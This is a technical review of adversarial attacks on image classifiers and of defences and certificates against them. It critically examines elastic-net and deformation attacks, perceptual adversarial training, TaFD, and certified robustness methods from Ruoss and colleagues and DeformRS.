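In the black-box setting, the gradient-sign attack left undefended networks with the lowest accuracy on every dataset. Its perturbation limit on CIFAR-10 was twice that of PGD, which may explain its lead there. On SVHN, where the limits were equal, the two attacks nearly tied. On MNIST, it matched PGD with a limit one-third as large. The elastic-net attack, which is not on the list of weak attacks, was the least effective on all three datasets. Chen and colleagues found high transfer rates for this attack, but those rates depended on a confidence margin, which Vijaykeerthy and colleagues do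 not list among their settings.

The gradient-sign attack looks weak as a test of the defended CIFAR-10 network. The cascade kept 89.4% accuracy under gradient-sign changes of up to 0.3 but only 37.5% under PGD changes of up to 0.1. Those PGD images are also within the 0.3 limit, so accuracy against the best attack at 0.3 is at most 37.5%.

### Longer attacks undo most of the gain

A second test by Vijaykeerthy and colleagues gives the strongest reason to doubt the defence. They doubled the number of steps and the limit for PGD, and doubled the number of iterations and the number of $c$ values for the elastic-net attack. The cascade's white-box accuracy then collapsed.

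| Dataset | Elastic-net, original | Elastic-net, doubled | PGD, original | PGD, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.6% | 10.3% | 96.9% | 1.2% |
| SVHN | 95.1% | 5.8% | 74.9% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.1% | 6.1% | 37.5% | 2.4% |

The PGD result on MNIST reveals little, because the doubled limit of 0.6 lets an attacker turn every image uniform grey. The elastic-net results are more informative. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 6.1% when the attack ran for ten iterations instead of five and used two values of $c$ instead of one, so the original figure largely reflects how briefly the attack ran. However, the elastic-net attack has no fixed limit on how much it changes an image, so the longer runs may also have made larger changes. Vijaykeerthy and colleagues do not report the size of these changes.

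Adding feature squeezing, which here rounds pixel values to fewer levels, raised accuracy under the doubled attacks to between 55% and 93%. This recovery is doubtful because the squeezed CIFAR-10 network scored higher under the doubled PGD attack (61.8%) than under the original (50.4%). The doubled attack's permitted set contains every image in the original's, so a competent attack cannot do worse with it. Rounding has zero gradient almost everywhere, and Vijaykeerthy and colleagues describe no change to the attacks to get around this.

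A cascade trained on the other three attacks but not on the gradient-sign attack kept 75.3% accuracy under that attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 13.8% without a defence. But the training included PGD, which repeats gradient-sign steps under the same norm, so this is weak evidence of robustness to an unfamiliar kind of attack.

### Elastic warping inside a pixel attack

The word is also used in research on transferable attacks. In *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026) use one network to compute a pixel change intended to fool others too. At each step they average the loss gradients over 20 randomly transformed copies of the current image and use the result to update the pixel change. This discourages changes that work only on the first network. The final image is the original plus a pixel change of at most 16/255,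 without any warping.

They tried elastic warping, among other transformations. The success rates below are for ResNet-50 as the first network and ConViT, a transformer, as the target.

| Transformation of the copies | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 13.7% |
| Elastic | 23.0% |
| Thin-plate spline | 37.5% |
| Affine | 41.3% |
| Perspective | 49.3% |

Even after tuning the strength of the warping, Liang and colleagues got an average of less than 70% over eight target networks, compared with 80.7% for perspective changes. They suggest that elastic warping distorts objects so much that the gradients become unreliable. These results measure how well warping helps a pixel attack transfer, not how well a network withstands warped images.

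### How to tell which "elastic" a table means

The settings beside a result usually settle the question.

| Meaning of "elastic" | Typical settings | What the size measures |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic-net attack | L1 weight $\beta$, search over $c$, confidence $\kappa$ | Pixel change, in the L1 or L2 norm |
| Elastic-deformation attack | Limit on offsets, width of the smoothing filter | Displacement, often in pixels |
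| Warping inside a pixel attack | Source and target networks, number of copies, warping strength | Pixel change, usually in the L-infinity norm |
| Random elastic distortion, as in ImageNet-C | Severity of the distortion, no search for errors | Strength of the distortion |

The citation is the next thing to check. A reference to Chen and colleagues means the elastic-net attack, while one to Xiao and colleagues or to ImageNet-UA indicates a deformation. If a paper gives neither settings nor a citation, its example images may help. Isolated specks on a uniformly white background suggest added pixel changes, while a shifted or bent outline on a clean background suggests a deformation.

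## Defences and guarantees against deformations

Training on Elastic deformations protected networks against the Elastic attack but did little against pixel changes, and networks trained on both attacks together overfitted. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) instead train against a single wider set containing every image that looks close enough to the original, whether the attacker bent it, recoloured it or added noise.

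### Perceptual adversarial training

People cannot judge every image during training, so Laidlaw and colleagues measure closeness with LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), a distance computed from a network's internal activations. Each layer outputs a list of numbers, one per channel, at every position in the image. LPIPS scales each list to an L2 norm of one, divides it by the square root of the number of positions in the layer, and joins the lists from all layers into one long vector $\phi(x)$. The distance between two images is

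$$d(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2$$

Suppose a layer has two channels, with activations of (3, 4) at some position, which scale to (0.6, 0.8). If a change to the image doubles both activations, the scaled values stay the same and this position adds nothing to the distance. If the activations instead become (4, 3), the scaled values become (0.8, 0.6), and the position adds 0.08 divided by the number of positions to the squared distance.

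To check LPIPS against human perception, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people an original and an altered image for one second each and asked whether they were the same. Across seven kinds of attack, LPIPS distances computed with AlexNet, an older image classifier, correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed the change. L-infinity and L2 distances varied widely between attacks that people noticed about equally often. A pixel-norm ball large enough to cover typical deformations would therefore also include badly corrupted images, and training on it would work poorly.

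Perceptual adversarial training, or PAT, is adversarial training with an LPIPS limit $\epsilon$ in place of a norm limit. Its attack maximises

$$\max_{k \neq y} z_k - z_y - \lambda \max\big(0,\ d(x, x') - \epsilon\big)$$

where the logits are those of the altered image $x'$. The penalty is zero within the limit and grows with the distance beyond it. The full attack, called LPA, tries several values of $\lambda$ and finally moves the image back inside the limit. Training uses a faster version, Fast-LPA, which skips both steps and so sometimes produces images outside the limit.

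LPIPS can take its activations from a fixed AlexNet or from the network being trained. In the second case, the distance changes as the network learns. Laidlaw and colleagues used ResNet-50 networks to compare both variants with ordinary adversarial training.

| Training | CIFAR-10: unaltered | L-infinity | stAdv | ImageNet-100: unaltered | L-infinity | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
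| L-infinity | 86.8% | 49.0% | 4.8% | 81.7% | 55.7% | 4.6% |
| L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 7.8% | 75.3% | 46.1% | 22.8% |
| stAdv | 86.2% | 0.1% | 53.9% | 77.1% | 2.6% | 65.3% |
| PAT, own activations | 82.4% | 30.2% | 46.4% | 72.6% | 45.0% | 51.3% |
| PAT, AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 64.5% | 75.7% | 46.8% | 39.0% |

PAT gave far more protection against stAdv than L-infinity or L2 training, although it used no deformations in training. With AlexNet on CIFAR-10, it did better against stAdv than training on stAdv, but its accuracy on unaltered images was almost 15 percentage points lower. On ImageNet-100, training on stAdv protected clearly better against stAdv than PAT did, but it gave almost no protection against L-infinity changes.

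Laidlaw and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks on all the narrower attacks together. Training on one randomly chosen attack at each step gave only 1.2% accuracy under stAdv. Training on whichever attack caused the highest loss gave 40.0%, but took about four times as long as PAT.

PAT changes only the weights, so a white-box attacker can use the network's gradients without adapting the attack. Laidlaw and colleagues used AutoAttack for the L-infinity and L2 tests, but they report no comparably strong search for deformations. They also tested PAT with LPA, which searches the kind of permitted set that PAT trains on. LPA reduced the accuracy of the most robust networks to 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100. High accuracy under stAdv therefore does not show that a network is robust to every change people would overlook. LPA may combine bending with other changes, so these figures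 do not measure how well PAT withstands a stronger attack that only bends the image.

### Benchmarks and defences for several attacks

Later benchmarks include stAdv among many other attacks. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) tests defences against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, and ranks them by average and worst-case robustness. One of the top three models on a CIFAR-10 leaderboard was trained with Fast-LPA. Such a ranking combines deformations with colour and pixel changes, so a high rank does not establish robustness to stAdv. Most of the attacks are white-box attacks chosen in advance, and the results may be inaccurate for models that do not meet the attacks' requirements.

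The range of attacks has continued to grow. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses 21 attacks, including some bounded in the L-infinity, L2 and L1 norms and another of Laidlaw and colleagues' perceptual attacks.

*TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) tries to explain why training on several kinds of attack at once works badly. To tell the classes apart, a classifier needs a large enough input gradient in some useful direction. Robustness to colour changes requires the gradient to have no component in the directions of those changes. The remaining components must then be larger, which makes the network more sensitive to pixel changes.

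Suppose the useful direction is (3, 4) and its dot product with the gradient must be at least 20. The shortest suitable gradient is (2.4, 3.2), which has length 4. If the first axis corresponds to a colour change, the gradient's first component must be zero, so the shortest suitable gradient becomes (0, 5), which is 25% longer. Xie and colleagues prove a general version of this result for colour changes, under a linear approximation, and leave the extension to deformations for future work.

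The TaFD defence sends different attacks through different parts of the network. A Fourier transform splits each training image into coarse and fine patterns. TaFD computes a typical profile for each attack from the strength of these patterns in brightness and colour, then sorts the profiles into groups. A small classifier learns to predict an image's group. TaFD uses that prediction to weight the frequencies at several points in the main network, and passes the result to a set of filters reserved for the group. A parallel set of filters processes every image.

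Xie and colleagues tested TaFD on the same five attacks used in training, including stAdv. The table compares it with training on the average loss over those attacks. MobileViT-XS is a small network that combines convolutions with a transformer.

| CIFAR-10 network | Defence | Unaltered | L-infinity | stAdv | Average of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | Average loss | 92.1% | 19.5% | 40.6% | 47.9% |
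| ResNet-34 | TaFD | 93.5% | 33.3% | 41.1% | 53.6% |
| MobileViT-XS | Average loss | 77.0% | 39.4% | 19.4% | 38.8% |
| MobileViT-XS | TaFD | 90.2% | 32.8% | 38.4% | 50.4% |

On ResNet-34, TaFD's advantage under stAdv was only half a percentage point, about the sampling error of a single accuracy figure on 10,000 test images. Most of its gain on that model came from the other attacks. On MobileViT-XS, TaFD roughly doubled accuracy under stAdv. On the harder datasets CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, it had the highest accuracy under stAdv of all the defences tested, but only 10% to 22%.

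These results are for an attack used in training, so they do not show how TaFD would handle an unfamiliar deformation. With the default six groups, each of the five training attacks could have its own filters. Xie and colleagues also kept stAdv at its training settings, apparently ten steps, while increasing the L-infinity and L2 attacks to 100. In the cascade experiment, accuracy under the elastic-net attack collapsed when the attack ran longer, so the stAdv figures may be too high.

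Xie and colleagues partly adapted the attacks to the defence. Switching abruptly to one set of filters gives no useful gradient, so they replaced the switch with a smooth mixture when computing gradients. In a separate test, the attacker also tried to make TaFD predict the wrong group. This often succeeded but did not lower the final classification accuracy. The test covered seven pixel and colour attacks but not stAdv, and the attacker had to balance two goals that required different changes to the image. A stronger attacker might first find the filters that handle an image worst, then optimise only against those.

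### Certificates from bounds on pixel values

A stronger attack can lower the accuracy measured under a weaker one. A certificate instead proves that no displacement field within a stated limit changes the predicted label. Ruoss and colleagues prove this for one network and one image at a time. Their certificate covers every field with offsets of at most $\delta$ pixels in each direction, provided that the offsets of neighbouring pixels differ by at most $\gamma$. It excludes fields that read from outside the image.

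The proof starts from the lowest and highest values each pixel can take. Between four pixel centres, bilinear sampling is linear in the horizontal position when the vertical position is fixed, and vice versa, so its extremes over any rectangle in that region lie at the corners. If $\delta$ is less than one pixel, the permitted sampling positions form four such rectangles around the pixel's centre, and checking their nine distinct corners is enough.

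For a greyscale image, if the field has no smoothness limit, these intervals are exact, because each combination of values within them comes from some field. In a colour image, each offset changes a pixel's three colour values together, so the intervals include images that no field can produce.

Ruoss and colleagues then pass the intervals through the network to bound the logits, using two existing methods, DeepPoly and mixed-integer programming. DeepPoly is fast, but the linear upper and lower bounds it computes for each unit can be loose. Mixed-integer programming is exact for networks built from piecewise linear functions, but much slower. The certificate holds if the true class's logit stays above all the others.

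Intervals alone do not capture smoothness. In an example by Ruoss and colleagues, two neighbouring pixels have values $x_0 = 0$ and $x_1 = 0.5$, and the true class leads by at least $x_1 - x_0 - 0.125$. With offsets of up to half a pixel, $x_0$ can rise to 0.25 and $x_1$ can fall to 0.25. The guaranteed lead is then −0.125, so the proof fails.

But this worst case requires the first pixel to read from half a pixel to its right and the second from half a pixel to its left. A smoothness limit of $\gamma = 0.25$ rules this out. To use the limit, Ruoss and colleagues bound the pixel values by linear functions of the horizontal offsets $v$ and $w$:

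$$x_0 \le 0.125 + 0.25v, \qquad x_1 \ge 0.5 + 0.5w$$

The lead is therefore at least $0.25 + 0.5w - 0.25v$. If $v$ and $w$ differ by at most 0.25, the lowest value of this bound is 0.0625, at $w = -0.5$ and $v = -0.25$, so the lead stays positive and the certificate holds. For a whole image, a linear program does the same calculation with all the pixels.

For each dataset, the table gives the share of 100 randomly chosen images that mixed-integer programming certified. The MNIST network was trained on deformations of up to half a pixel, and the CIFAR-10 network was trained with a method that makes robustness to pixel changes easier to prove.

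| Limit per direction $\delta$, pixels | Limit between neighbours $\gamma$, pixels | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | None | 97% | 56% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 98% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0.001 | 98% | 73% |
| 0.5 | None | 76% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 85% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 89% | 48% |

Under the strictest smoothness limit, the offsets across a row of 32 pixels can differ by at most 0.031 pixels, so the whole row moves by nearly the same amount. With a limit of 0.1, the offset can change from −0.3 to 0.3 within six pixels.

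The CIFAR-10 network classifies only 43.57% of unaltered images correctly, so its rates are not certified accuracies over all test images. If the rates refer to correctly classified images, the 60% in the second row corresponds to a certified accuracy of about 26%.

An image that a verifier fails to certify may still be robust. For the MNIST network at 0.5 pixels without a smoothness limit, DeepPoly certified no images, while mixed-integer programming certified 76%. Mixed-integer programming is slower, however, and its runtime soon becomes a problem. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, it certified 89% of images at $\delta = 0.4$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, but took an average of 1,168 seconds per image. That network's accuracy on unaltered images was only 27.7%.

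Ruoss and colleagues did not certify any ImageNet networks, because ordinary ones are not provably robust and adversarially trained ones had low clean and certified accuracy at the time. Computing the intervals is fast even for large images. The method also cannot handle rotations, which move pixels far from the centre by large distances, so they recommend specialised methods for these.

### Averaging over random deformations

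Changing the classifier itself makes it possible to certify larger networks. *DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) uses randomised smoothing, which averages a network's output probabilities over many random versions of the input. The method creates these versions by adding random offsets to the positions from which pixels take their values, and the smoothed classifier returns the class with the highest average probability.

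Let $p_A$ be the average probability of that class and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. If the random offsets follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the answer stays the same for every additional displacement field $\psi$ with

$$\|\psi\|_2 \le \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. The proof relies on averaging, which prevents the output from changing abruptly. After conversion by $\Phi^{-1}$, each class's probability changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of field length. The gap between the top two classes therefore shrinks by at most $2/\sigma$ per unit, which gives the formula. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the certified length is $1.28\sigma$.

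The certificate applies to the averaged classifier, whose probabilities cannot be calculated exactly. Alfarra and colleagues use 100 random deformations to pick the class and 100,000 more to estimate a lower bound on $p_A$. Because this bound is estimated from samples, each certificate has a failure probability of 0.001, whereas those of Ruoss and colleagues are certain.

The limit applies to the L2 length of the whole field, which combines the offsets of all pixels. On CIFAR-10, Alfarra and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 60% at a length of 2 pixels. Within this limit, one pixel could move by 2 pixels if the others stayed still, but if all 1,024 pixels move equally, each can move by only $2/\sqrt{1024}$, or a sixteenth of a pixel. Certifying a uniform shift of 2 pixels would require a length of 64. (The formula printed in *DeformRS* gives about 45, apparently because of a misplaced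 square root.) For a fixed limit, the certified uniform shift shrinks as the number of pixels grows.

Restricting the kind of deformation avoids this problem. Alfarra and colleagues add random noise to a few parameters, such as an angle or a horizontal and vertical shift, and certify robustness only to changes in those parameters. The table gives the certified accuracies, which count only correctly classified images.

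| Deformation | Limit | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any displacement field | Total length of 2 pixels | 90% | 60% | Not reported |
| Shift of the whole image | 5 pixels | 99.2% | 88.8% | 48.2% |
| Rotation | 10° (30° on MNIST) | 96.9% | 91.8% | 39.0% |
| Scaling | 20% (15% on ImageNet) | 98.7% | 90.3% | 42.8% |

For shifts, rotations and scaling, Alfarra and colleagues trained separate networks and chose the best noise level for each result, so no single network achieved all these figures. They also trained a CIFAR-10 network for a combination of shifts of up to 5 pixels, rotations of up to 10° and scaling of up to 20%. Its certified accuracy was 50.4%.

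The finite number of samples limits how large a deformation can be certified. Even if all 100,000 deformed images get the same label with full confidence, the lower bound on $p_A$ stays slightly below one, and the certified distance cannot exceed about $3.8\sigma$. For shifts on CIFAR-10, the smallest noise level was 1.6 pixels, which gives a maximum of about 6 pixels. At this noise level, certified accuracy was 73.0% at 6 pixels and zero at 8. More noise extends the range but usually lowers accuracy somewhat at short distances.

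A certificate for shifts does not cover an stAdv or Elastic attack, which can move neighbouring parts of the image in different directions. Alfarra and colleagues come closer to covering such attacks by certifying gentle wave-like deformations described by eight coefficients. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 80% at a radius of 0.2, but this radius is measured in the coefficients and is hard to translate into visible bending. Describing most of the deformation fields that stAdv can produce takes far more than eight coefficients.

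### Why pixel-change certificates do not carry over

A certificate for an L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 covers a deformed image only if no pixel value has changed by more than 8/255. The half-pixel shift of a single row exceeded this limit at a sharp edge, and even a displacement of 0.3 pixels can change a value there by 0.3.

Enlarging the ball to 0.3 would include this deformation, but the network would then also have to withstand changes of 0.3 in flat regions, where small displacements change nothing. The intervals of Ruoss and colleagues avoid this because they are wide at edges and have zero width in flat regions. Their certificate therefore does not cover pixel changes in flat regions, so a network may need both kinds of certificate.

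### What a certified displacement means for a viewer

A displacement limit in pixels has to come with the width of the image. When a CIFAR-10 image is shown 10 centimetres wide, each pixel is about 3 millimetres across, so a displacement of 0.3 pixels is just under 1 millimetre, a sixteenth of a pixel is 0.2 millimetres, and 5 pixels is about 16 millimetres. In an ImageNet photograph 224 pixels wide, shown at the same size, 0.3 pixels is 0.13 millimetres.

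A 16-millimetre shift of the whole picture is obvious next to the original, but the object remains easy to recognise. A much smaller but jagged displacement field can look less natural. A certified displacement therefore describes only the geometry of the change, and judging its visibility would take a human study like the one Laidlaw and colleagues ran for LPIPS.

The certified displacements for general fields are still small compared with those that attacks have used. ADef's successful fields averaged a little over 1 pixel on undefended MNIST networks. For an MNIST network trained to be provably robust, Ruoss and colleagues certified 95% of images at 0.3 pixels but only 13% at 0.9 pixels, using the same measure of size and no smoothness limit.
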